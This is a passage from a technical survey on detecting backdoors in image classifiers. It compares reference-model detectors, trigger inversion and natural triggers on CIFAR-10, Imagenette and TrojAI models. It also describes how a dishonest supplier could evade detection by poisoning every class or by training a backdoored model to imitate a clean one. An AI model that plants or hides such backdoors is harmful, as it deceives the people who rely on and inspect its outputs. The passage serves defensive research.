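| Images in the horse class | Frequency of "horse" | Pull if frequency is the cause | Pull if learned rejection is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 horses | 10% | No | No |
| 5,000 horses | 14.3% | Yes | No |
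| 3,333 horses and 1,667 fruit and vegetables | 14.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 1,666 horses and 1,667 fruit and vegetables | 10% | No | Yes |

Each row would need at least a dozen models with different random seeds, and the experimenter should record confidence as well as counts. The test photographs should come from a dataset not used for training. In the last row, halving the number of horses might itself change which images the network labels "horse". A fifth group with 1,666 horses and nothing else in the class would measure that effect.

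The same design works for patch triggers if triggered images replace the fruit and vegetables. The excess-margin explanation then predicts a pull in both poisoned groups, mainly on photographs that resemble the trigger. The frequency explanation predicts a pull only in the groups where "horse" is more common.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison on OOD inputs. Wang and colleagues ran parts of it, measuring maximum margin. They trained clean models on 1,000 images from each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and a larger number of trucks, both with ordinary sampling and with sampling that compensates for the imbalance. Only severe imbalance caused false alarms from MM-BD, whereas their backdoored model had an abnormal margin even with balanced classes. So either a backdoor or a sufficiently oversized class can produce excess margin on its own. In the semantic backdoors on CIFAR-10,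 the target class was only 1.5 times the size of the others. This imbalance is probably moderate by that standard, but an advantage too small to trigger MM-BD could still decide the label of a photograph whose logits are nearly equal.

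## Trials of backdoor detectors

A detector can identify a backdoored model if clean and backdoored models respond differently to some set of inputs, by more than clean models normally differ from each other. It doesn't need to explain why the target class attracts unfamiliar images. Berta and colleagues built a detector on this principle and tested it on the same pools of models used for the OOD counts. It worked well with ordinary test images and much less reliably with random noise.

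### Mystery shopping

The detector is meant for a consumer protection authority that wants to check a company that trains models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, supplies the training data and specifies the training recipe. Even an honest company can't return exactly the model that the authority would have trained, because parallel computing and rounding make training slightly unpredictable. A dishonest company could hide a backdoor behind this variation, so the authority first has to learn how much clean models vary:

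1. Train several clean reference models with the agreed data and recipe, changing only the random seeds.
2. Train as many backdoored models, each with a random kind of OOD image added to one class.
3. Run a set of test inputs through all the models and measure how far each model's outputs lie from those of each clean model.
4. Score each model by the median of its distances from the clean models.
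5. Choose the threshold that best separates the clean reference models from the backdoored ones.
6. Score the company's model in the same way and flag it if the score is above the threshold.

In symbols, the score of a model $\theta$ is

$$s(\theta) = \text{median}\,\{\, d(\theta, \theta_i) : \theta_i \in M,\ \theta_i \neq \theta \,\}$$

where $M$ is the set of clean reference models and $d$ is the distance between two models. Because the score is a median, one odd reference model has little influence on it.

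The best threshold has the highest Youden's J, which is the fraction of backdoored models the detector flags, plus the fraction of clean models it passes, minus one. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, accuracy is $(J + 1)/2$.

Berta and colleagues tested the detector on pools of 14 backdoored and 14 clean models, treating each model in turn as the suspect and setting the threshold from the other 27. A J of 0.86 on such a pool means 26 correct decisions and two errors, an accuracy of 93%. If the detector misses one backdoored model and flags one clean model, for example, it classifies 13 of 14 correctly in each group, and J is $13/14 + 13/14 - 1 \approx 0.86$.

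### The distance between two models

Berta and colleagues tried several ways to compare two models on a single input. The most reliable was the cosine distance between their logits:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the two models' logit vectors for the input $x$. The distance depends on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. Suppose a clean three-class model gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). A suspect model that gives (4, 1, 3) predicts the same label, but the distance is 0.19. A suspect that gives (8, 2, 0) has a distance of zero. One that gives (9, 6, 5) has the same softmax probabilities as the clean model, but the distance is 0.15. The measure can therefore detect a change in the overall level of the logits that the probabilities hide.

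The detector then combines the distances on all the test inputs into one number. The standard deviation worked better overall than the average, median or maximum. A suspect with a distance of 0.1 on every input has the same average as one with a distance of 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, but the first has a standard deviation of 0 and the second 0.3. A backdoor in a single class would probably produce something like the second pattern, with close agreement on most inputs and sharp disagreement on a few.

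### Five kinds of test input

The test inputs were training images, held-out test images, adversarial images, inverted images and random pixels. Only the random pixels are ordinary OOD inputs. The team made the adversarial images by changing test images in ten steps to increase the model's error, altering each colour value by at most 0.1 in total on a scale from 0 to 1.

The inverted images are an attempt to reconstruct what the backdoor responds to. The authority looks for images that the suspect confidently assigns to a class although they are unlike that class's training images. It starts from a real training image of class $y$, with features $h$ in the layer before the logits, and searches for new features:

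$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat h}\left[\gamma \cos(h, \hat h) - p_y(\hat h)\right]$$

The first term pushes the features away from those of the real image, and the second keeps the probability of class $y$ high. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.1. A second network then generates a fairly realistic image whose features are close to $h^*$. The team made ten such images per class and kept only those for which the suspect model gave the intended class a probability of at least 50%. When they inverted a model whose horse class also contained fruit and vegetables, the images for "horse" looked like fruit.

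These are the values of J. The adversarially trained columns give the pool with the smaller training perturbation first:

| Test inputs | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00, 0.86 |
| Adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00, 0.86 |
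| Inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64, 0.71 |
| Random pixels | 0.79 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29, 0.43 |

Ordinary test images do well, which is a little surprising because backdoored models classify them as accurately as clean models do. But the distance uses all ten logits, and if one class covers both horses and apples, its logits are presumably somewhat different even on a picture of a ship.

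Random pixels led to 25 correct decisions out of 28 on the normally trained CIFAR-10 models, as many as the training images did. On one Imagenette pool, however, they led to only 18, which guessing would equal or beat about 9% of the time. Adversarial training, which the authority can request as part of the recipe, improved the results with test images on CIFAR-10 but worsened those with random pixels.

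All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after comparing every combination on four of the six pools. The pools are also small, so even 28 correct decisions out of 28 are compatible with a true J of about 0.8.

The best choice of test input also changed with the architecture and the task. The first three rows below are CIFAR-10 models, and all five pools had normal training:

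| Models | Test | Adversarial | Inverted | Training | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Dog breeds (ResNet-18) | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Faces (ResNet-18) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.71 | -0.43 |

Random pixels came last or joint last in every row except ConvNeXt, where inverted images did worse. On the face models they led to only eight correct decisions, fewer than guessing would give. Berta and colleagues point out that the authority can choose the task, architecture and test inputs that work best on its own reference models. That is a fair defence for mystery shopping, but it doesn't help someone inspecting a finished face recogniser.

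### Other detectors on the same models

Berta and colleagues also ran several existing detectors on these pools. The table gives the range of J over the three levels of robustness and, where a detector needs example images, over the sets they tried:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | -0.07 to 0.36 | 0.00 |
| DF-TND | 0.00 | Not tested |
| SCALE-UP | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
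| SODA | 0.07 to 0.64 | Not tested |
| Ex-Ray | Not tested | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.79 |

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced K-Arm in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* and reported outstanding results on models from the TrojAI competitions. K-Arm searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to a given class, and flags the model if that pattern is unusually small. Most of the backdoored TrojAI models have patch triggers, and none has a semantic backdoor. A semantic backdoor has no small pattern to find, because turning a ship into an apple requires changing most of the image.

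SCALE-UP, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, judges single inputs instead of whole models. It multiplies all the pixel values of an image by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of factors and $C(x)$ is the predicted label. If four of the five brightened copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. Guo and colleagues found that triggered images keep the target label when brightened, while clean images tend to lose theirs. Because the authority has no backdoor images to test, Berta and colleagues combined the scores of test, training or inverted images into one score for the model. The results were weak even though they chose the threshold that gave the best J on each pool.

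SCALE-UP comes close to testing the OOD response. Multiplying pixel values by 11 makes every value above 9% of the maximum fully bright, so the copies look little like photographs. But the score measures only whether the predicted label stays the same, not which class replaces it. A tester could run the same brightened images through clean and backdoored models and count how many each model assigns to each class.

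SODA is the only detector in the table designed for semantic backdoors. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) change the output of one neuron at a time in the last hidden layer and measure how much each class's output changes. This gives each class a profile of which neurons matter to it. SODA then correlates each profile with the average profile of the other classes and looks for a class whose correlation stands out. In one digit classifier, the backdoor made the model read an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes.

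In Sun and colleagues' own trial, SODA judged all 21 models correctly, 14 backdoored and seven clean. The backdoors were of the older kind, such as green cars labelled "frog". On the CIFAR-10 models with added OOD images, SODA reached 0.64 on the most robust pool and did little better than guessing on the other two. The two kinds of backdoor may leave different traces, so SODA's success in the first trial is weak evidence that it can detect the newer kind.

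Ex-Ray looks for a trigger that pushes images into a class, then checks whether the model represents those images in the same way as the class's natural images. It did no better than K-Arm's best result. ModelDiff was the only existing method that came close to the new detector. It measures the distance between two models by how their outputs change under adversarial perturbation, so Berta and colleagues could use it inside their own procedure with the same 27 reference models. K-Arm and DF-TND, by contrast, examine only the suspect model. Much of the new detector's advantage may therefore come from the reference models rather than from how it measures distance.

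### Why noise suits patch triggers better

DF-TND deserves a closer look because it can start from pure noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, paste a pattern $\delta$ onto a starting image $x$ through a mask $m$, as an attacker would paste a patch trigger. They choose the pattern and the mask so that the neurons just before the logits respond as strongly as possible to the resulting image $\hat x$:

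$$\max_{m,\,\delta,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(\hat x) - \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The response of neuron $i$ is $r_i$. The weights $w_i$ add up to one and can concentrate on whichever neurons respond most, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the changed area small. The search doesn't aim at any particular class. Afterwards, DF-TND calculates how much each class's logit $z_k$ has risen, averaged over $N$ starting images:

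$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[z_k(\hat x_j) - z_k(x_j)\right]$$

The detector flags a model if any class's logit rises by more than a threshold, and it names that class as the target. In one clean network, no logit rose by more than 10. In a backdoored network, the target's logit rose by at least 600, and the changed pixels resembled the trigger. Across ten backdoored and ten clean networks, the AUROC was 0.99 whether the detector started from photographs or from noise. Thresholds between 55 and 400 flagged more than 85% of the backdoored networks and fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

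DF-TND classified every CIFAR-10 model with a semantic backdoor as clean, since the highest score was 14.22 and the threshold was 100. These scores resemble those of the clean network above. However, Berta and colleagues used DF-TND's default threshold, and the scores may still contain information despite a J of zero at that threshold. The threshold may transfer poorly between models, since DF-TND also missed most of the trigger backdoors in the HTell study.

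Noise may work better on patch triggers because a patch is a small, fixed arrangement of pixels. Some of the noise will resemble the patch by chance, and an optimiser that starts from noise can create it by changing a few pixels. An apple trigger is a large object with a coherent shape, colour and texture, which random pixels almost never produce. DF-TND could in principle produce one, but its penalty on the changed area discourages this. The inverted images avoid this problem because the generator produces whole pictures.

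If this is right, a network that learned to recognise fruit may respond to noise much like a clean network. The remaining differences would come mostly from random seeds, which would explain why random pixels separated the models poorly. Class imbalance can't easily explain why noise worked better on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette, where the imbalance was probably larger.

The comparison between patch triggers and semantic backdoors is flawed, though. Erichson and colleagues used noise far stronger than any normal pixel value and measured confidence, while Berta and colleagues used uniform random images and measured distances between models. These differences in noise and measurement could account for part of the difference in results. Running Erichson and colleagues' strong noise through the models with semantic backdoors could test this.

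### Poisoning every class, and hiding the backdoor

A company could put a different backdoor in each class, which defeats detectors that search for one unusual class. On CIFAR-10 models with all ten classes poisoned, SODA's J was 0.14 with normal training and 0.21 with the stronger adversarial training. Poisoning every class increases a model's distance from clean models, and Berta and colleagues separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly with every kind of test input except random pixels, for which J was 0.79 and 0.86.

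Hiding a single backdoor is more effective. A company that knows the test can train its backdoored model to imitate a clean model's outputs on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues tried this at several strengths and found that the backdoor became harder to activate as the training put more weight on imitation. In a trial with 25 clean models and 25 backdoored models, 15 of which had hidden backdoors, J fell to 0.48 with test images. With inverted images it was 0.72, which is 43 correct decisions out of 50. The authority had 180 reference models for this trial, some with hidden backdoors. Universal Litmus Patterns, the method with learned test images, reached a J of 0.28 with the same reference models.

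These results suggest that OOD inputs could help expose a hidden backdoor, which the simpler trials don't show. Training a model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images doesn't directly constrain how it handles unfamiliar ones, and the inverted images are deliberately unlike the training data. Photographs of unrelated subjects might work in the same way. The company could respond by training the model to imitate a clean one on unrelated photographs too, but it would have to leave out the backdoor's own images and probably those that resemble them.

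Adding reference models helped much less than improving the test inputs. The team trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored Imagenette models, set aside ten of each for testing, and drew reference pools of different sizes from the rest. Beyond very small pools, extra models brought no significant gain. The procedure takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse the reference models as long as the task stays secret.

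### Class shares as a detector

Berta and colleagues plotted how many OOD images each model assigned to each class but did not turn those counts into a detector. The authority could do so by comparing the share of OOD images that the suspect model assigns to each class with the shares for its clean reference models.

The threshold would need care, because the authority doesn't know which class to look at. Suppose it has 14 clean models and flags a suspect if any class's share is higher than in all 14. For a single class, a clean suspect has a one in fifteen chance of that. Over ten classes, if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

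$$1 - \left(\frac{14}{15}\right)^{10} \approx 50\%$$

The shares add up to 100%, so they aren't quite independent, but the rule would still flag far too many clean models. The authority would have to measure how far a share exceeds the clean range and use its backdoored reference models to set a threshold for flagging.

DistScan, a detector from August 2026, does use the distribution of predicted classes, though for a different task and on familiar images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, study object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each one. Such a model first produces a large number of candidate boxes and then discards weak and overlapping ones. DistScan counts the labels of the candidates on clean images, before the overlapping ones are gone, and compares their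 distribution $\hat B$ with the class frequencies $\hat R$ in the training data. Its score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match:

$$D = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\hat B \,\|\, Q) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\hat R \,\|\, Q), \qquad Q = \tfrac12(\hat B + \hat R)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For example, suppose the objects in the training data are 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs. The divergence is about 0.0002 for a model whose candidates are 48% people, 31% cars and 21% dogs, and about 0.02 for one whose candidates are 38% people, 24% cars and 38% dogs.

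In tests on 288 models, 72 of them clean, DistScan's average accuracy was 97.0%. The thresholds were chosen to maximize accuracy on these same models, which inflates the result. The AUROC, which this choice doesn't affect, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in these tests and averaged 0.87 on a further set of attacks and architectures.

When an attack had a target class, the backdoored models predicted that class more often even on clean images. Berta and colleagues' OOD counts show a similar bias toward the target class. Part of the bias is in very low-confidence predictions. DistScan keeps candidates with a confidence as low as 0.0005. Raising the cutoff to 0.05 reduced its accuracy on one of the two datasets from 100% to 90.7% for one architecture and from 96.3% to 71.3% for the other.

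An inspector of image classifiers couldn't use DistScan's baseline unchanged, because it assumes that a clean model's predictions follow the training frequencies. That assumption is reasonable for familiar images but not for unrelated photographs.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

A detector that is right 93% of the time can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose it detects 93% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 7% of clean ones, which corresponds to a J of 0.86. If 1% of models have backdoors, a check of 10,000 models would turn out like this:

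| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Clean | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| Total | 786 | 9,214 | 10,000 |

Only 93 of the 786 alarms, about 12%, are correct. If the authority tested only companies it already had reason to suspect, and 20% of their models had backdoors, about 77% of the alarms would be correct.

Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching the last few backdoors, at least when backdoors are rare. The pools are too small to confirm that a detector has a low false-alarm rate. If it flags none of 14 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the authority would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

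A cheaper remedy is to order a second model from any company whose first model raises an alarm. If the errors are independent and a dishonest company puts a backdoor in every model, about 86 of the 100 dishonest companies would raise two alarms, compared with about 49 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 64% of the double alarms would be correct. But some errors would repeat. Berta and colleagues warn that their detector could also flag a company that saves money by training for fewer epochs than agreed, and a second model from that company would probably raise the same alarm.

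## What the response reveals about a backdoor

An inspector may already suspect a model, perhaps because two models from the same company have failed Berta and colleagues' test. The inspector then needs to find out which class is the target, what triggers the backdoor, and whether anyone planted it. OOD inputs can help identify the target class. Finding the trigger usually requires a search through the model, and determining whether anyone planted the backdoor is hardest.

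### Inferring the target class

Comparing the suspect model's OOD shares with those of clean models can also suggest which class is the target. For each class, the inspector can take the suspect's share, subtract the clean models' average and divide by their standard deviation. The class with the highest result is the best guess. Guessing the target is easier than deciding whether a backdoor exists, because ranking the classes requires no threshold.

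The guess is right more often when the pull is stronger. If clean shares follow a bell curve and the classes vary independently, a target two standard deviations above its clean average would come first among ten classes about two times in three, and one three standard deviations above would do so about nine times in ten. Berta and colleagues' data could show how large the excess typically is, since the team recorded every model's counts and knew its target.

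Poisoning several classes makes the targets compete. Suppose a clean model spreads its OOD images evenly over ten classes, and the backdoor raises each target's logit by the same amount, enough to give a single target 40% of the images. With the Gumbel-distributed logits used earlier, the shares would be:

| Number of targets | Share of each target | Share of each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.7% |
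| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

When five of the ten classes are backdoor targets, the low shares of OOD images assigned to the other five are as informative as the high shares assigned to the targets. If all ten are targets, the shares look like a clean model's. But Berta and colleagues used a different kind of OOD image for each class in that case, so counting the predictions separately for each subject might still reveal that the model classifies fruit as "horse" and furniture as "truck".

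### Recovering what sets the backdoor off

The same count by subject could identify a single semantic backdoor, because the model assigns most images of the trigger subject to the target class. An inspector with a large collection of labelled photographs could look for a subject that the model assigns to the suspected class far more often than other subjects. If the model labels 90% of fruit photographs "horse" but only 25% of telephone photographs, fruit is probably the trigger. This works only if the collection includes the trigger subject.

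Without such a collection, the inspector can generate images from the model. When Berta and colleagues did this, their inverted images for "horse" looked like fruit. The fruit was harder to recognise when they had trained the model to imitate a clean one very closely, but that backdoor was also harder to activate.

For a patch trigger, Erichson and colleagues' gradient map can suggest where the patch goes. Trigger inversion, the kind of search that K-Arm performs, looks for the patch itself:

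$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, t\big)\right] + \lambda\|m\|$$

The first term is small when the pattern $\Delta$, pasted through the mask $m$, makes the model $f$ assign images to class $t$. The second term keeps the mask small.

A semantic backdoor has no small patch to find, and allowing a larger mask doesn't help much because the optimiser could then fill it with a horse, which a clean model would also label "horse".

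Even for a patch trigger, the search returns a pattern that works, which may not be the one the attacker used.

### Triggers the attacker never chose

A third party can control a backdoored classifier without finding the original trigger, according to *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020). Sun and colleagues made their own triggers by hand from distorted photographs.

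When an optimiser alters a photograph to fool an ordinary network, the changes usually look like noise to a person. To get more legible changes, the team put a denoiser $D$ in front of the classifier $f$ and let many noisy copies of each image vote on the label:

$$f_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(D(x + \eta)) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The researchers then altered photographs heavily until this smoothed classifier misclassified them. When the classifier was backdoored, blotches of strong colour appeared in the photographs, often in the trigger's colours. The researchers picked a blotch by eye and made a new trigger, 30 pixels wide, by either cutting out the blotch or making a plain square of the same colour.

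They tried this on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, using BadNets and two attacks in which the poisoned images have correct-looking labels. For comparison, they also tested MESA, an automated method that models a whole distribution of triggers, and random crops from the distorted photographs. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack and number of classes | Original trigger | Handmade trigger | MESA | Random crop |
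|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 2 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 65.3 | 20.4 |
| BadNets, 5 | 72.6 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 11.0 |
| Hidden trigger, 2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 54.9 | 14.9 |
| Hidden trigger, 5 | 74.6 | 82.3 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
| Clean label, 2 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 35.9 | 8.2 |
| Clean label, 5 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 40.1 | 18.0 |

The handmade trigger outperformed the original in every case. The comparison slightly favours the handmade trigger, since the 89.2% is the best result among several patches for that model. The team had also made the BadNets and hidden-trigger models by retraining only the last layer of an existing network. Such a model can't develop new neurons for the trigger, so it has to recognise it from existing features, which probably makes substitutes easier to find.

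The method also worked on TrojAI models, which Sun and colleagues hadn't trained and whose exact triggers they didn't know. The average success rate across 20 models per round fell from 98.8% in round 0 to 82.2% in round 3. These tests covered only patch triggers, and the team doesn't claim the method works on triggers that use image filters or warping.

The new triggers may look nothing like the original. One classifier for pandas and airplanes had a black-and-white trigger that blended in with the pandas, and no clear blotches appeared. Two noisy crops still worked as triggers on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger. An inspector who recovers a working trigger therefore learns that the model is vulnerable, and probably learns the target class, but may not learn what the attacker's trigger looks like.

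Because the method depends on human judgement, the team also ran a user study. Fifteen people with a computer science background, in three groups of five, judged whether each of 50 TrojAI models had a backdoor. The group that saw the smoothed images was right 89% of the time. The second group saw images that fooled the unsmoothed classifier and was right 68% of the time. The third used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction, and was right 52% of the time. In groups this small, one talented participant could noticeably shift the average. But the patches made by the first group succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models and caused only 6% errors on clean ones, which is hard to attribute to talent.

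### Perturbations that transfer

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, built on this work and replaced the human eye with a count. For each image $x_j$, they find a small change $\delta_j$ that makes the model misclassify it. Then they add the same change to all the other images. The "fool rate" is the fraction of combinations in which the predicted class changes. The "fool concentration" is the largest fraction that changes to any single class $k$:

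$$\text{FC} = \max_k \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{C(x_i + \delta_j) = k \ \text{and}\ C(x_i) \neq k\}$$

Here $C$ is the predicted class and $n$ is the number of images. In a clean model, a change that makes one shirt register as a "coat" usually has little effect on the prediction for a shoe. If the model is backdoored, the optimiser may find a change similar to the trigger, which works on nearly every image.

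They first tested this on small pictures of clothing, with one model for each combination of network and trigger:

| Trigger | Convolutional network, fool rate | Fool concentration | Fully connected network, fool rate | Fool concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Checkerboard | 30% | 15% | 50% | 34% |
| Watermark | 31% | 31% | 68% | 66% |
| Three pixels flipped | 79% | 77% | 64% | 60% |
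| One pixel flipped | 81% | 75% | 67% | 62% |

The last two triggers have no fixed pattern. The three-pixel trigger makes bright pixels dark and dark pixels bright, so the required change differs from image to image. The one-pixel trigger keeps the pixel's distribution within each class unchanged. Yet fixed changes transferred between images in these models too, so the networks had apparently learned something cruder and broader than the attacker's rule.

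The extra vulnerability doesn't always shift predictions to a single class. In the convolutional network with the checkerboard, only half of the changed predictions went to the most common new class. That class would be the natural guess for the backdoor's target, but Huster and Ekwedike don't report how often this guess would be right.

On TrojAI rounds 1 to 3, the method distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87. When Huster and Ekwedike calibrated it on one round and tested it on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

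Both studies support the idea that a backdoor covers a wider region than its trigger. But their inputs were familiar pictures, such as pandas or shirts, with changes found by an optimiser, so neither study tested ordinary OOD inputs.

The random crops are the best evidence that this difference matters. They came from the same distorted photographs as the handmade triggers and presumably looked just as strange, but their success rate was at most 20.4% on ImageNet and 8% on the TrojAI models in the user study, so a strange patch isn't enough to set off a backdoor. Thousands of different patches may set one off and still be so rare among all possible images that a picture of a cow or a teapot hardly ever contains one. Researchers could check whether models with a high fool concentration also assign more pictures of cows and teapots to the target class.

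### Backdoors that nobody planted

Normally trained classifiers can have working triggers, so finding one doesn't prove that a model was attacked. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, and used optimisation to search for triggers. They found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class.

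In 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patch succeeded between 75.9% and 95.5% of the time. Some kinds of trigger occurred naturally much less often, and WaNet-style warping had an average success rate of only 31.5%. These figures are the highest among five or six randomly chosen target classes per model, so an average class may be less vulnerable.

This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, whose handmade patches hardly affected clean classifiers. Tao and colleagues probably got a different result because they searched much harder, optimising each trigger on at least a hundred images at once. If so, an inspector who finds a trigger with an optimiser has learned little about whether the model is backdoored, though failing to make one by hand is some evidence that it is clean.

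Tao and colleagues think that natural backdoors come mainly from the training data. They optimised triggers to fool three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on models with other architectures. Most of the triggers still worked on over 70% of images. This suggests testing a trigger recovered from a suspect model on clean reference models. If it works on them too, it is probably natural. If it doesn't, it might still be natural, because a trigger optimised on a single model might transfer less well than one optimised on three.

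### Telling natural triggers from injected ones

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a trigger found by another scanner resembles the ordinary differences between two classes. In one clean ImageNet model, for example, a patch 25 pixels wide caused 78% of hummingbird images to be classified as juncos. The patch looked like a junco's eye and beak, so the model was arguably just recognising part of a junco.

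To make the comparison, Ex-Ray splits the network at a hidden layer. The first part $g$ turns an image into features, and the second part $h$ turns the features into a label. For an image $x_v$ of the original class $V$ and an image $x_t$ of the target class $T$, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of features that swaps the two labels when it exchanges their values:

$$h\big(M g(x_t) + (1-M)\, g(x_v)\big) = T, \qquad h\big(M g(x_v) + (1-M)\, g(x_t)\big) = V$$

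The mask $M$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 means a full exchange. Ex-Ray computes one mask $M_1$ for hummingbirds and juncos, and another, $M_2$, for hummingbirds with and without the patch. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta\, \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right)$$

Suppose $M_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0)$. A trigger with $M_2 = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0)$ has an overlap of 1.8, which is all of the smaller mask, so it is natural. A trigger with $M_2 = (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.9)$ has an overlap of 0.2 out of 2.1, so Ex-Ray would treat it as injected. (If the overlap is too small, a second check tests whether each mask can do the other's job.)

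Liu and colleagues combined Ex-Ray with ABS, a scanner that finds most injected triggers but raises many false alarms. These are the results for TrojAI models with polygon patches:

| TrojAI round | Backdoored models | Clean models | Detected, ABS alone | Detected, with Ex-Ray | False alarms, ABS alone | False alarms, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 276 | 552 | 254 | 198 | 218 | 19 |
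| 3 | 252 | 504 | 235 | 200 | 208 | 46 |
| 4 | 143 | 504 | 137 | 105 | 355 | 53 |

In round 2, Ex-Ray removed 91% of the false alarms but also 22% of the correct detections, and overall accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.3%. That is a good tradeoff when backdoors are rare.

Ex-Ray mistakenly classified one backdoored model's trigger, a red polygon, as natural because a red border happened to distinguish the target sign from the original one. An attacker could cause this mistake on purpose by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. Ex-Ray also failed on two signs so alike that almost any small change turned one into the other, since such changes needn't resemble the features that separate the classes.

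Liu and colleagues found another difference when they tried to repair five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models by retraining them on images with the recovered triggers. After retraining, the smallest working trigger grew from an average of 19 pixels to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The natural triggers in clean models seem harder to remove, probably because the model's real task depends on many of the same features.

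### A high OOD share without an attack

Ex-Ray compares two known classes, so it can't directly determine why a telephone gets the label "horse", but the same ambiguity applies there. Clean classifiers have uneven OOD shares, and mistakes in the data could make those shares more uneven. If somebody collected pictures for an "apple" class by web search and also got a few hundred laptops, the trained model would have much the same flaw as one with a semantic backdoor. Nobody could tell from its outputs whether the laptops were included by accident.

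Retraining can narrow down the cause. If clean reference models trained on the same data have the same high share, the data or the training recipe is responsible. If only the suspect model has it, the supplier probably did something different, which might be an attack or careless training. This reasoning requires data that the inspector trusts. If the supplier provided the data, the reference models would inherit any poison in it, so a matching share would not rule out an attack by the supplier.
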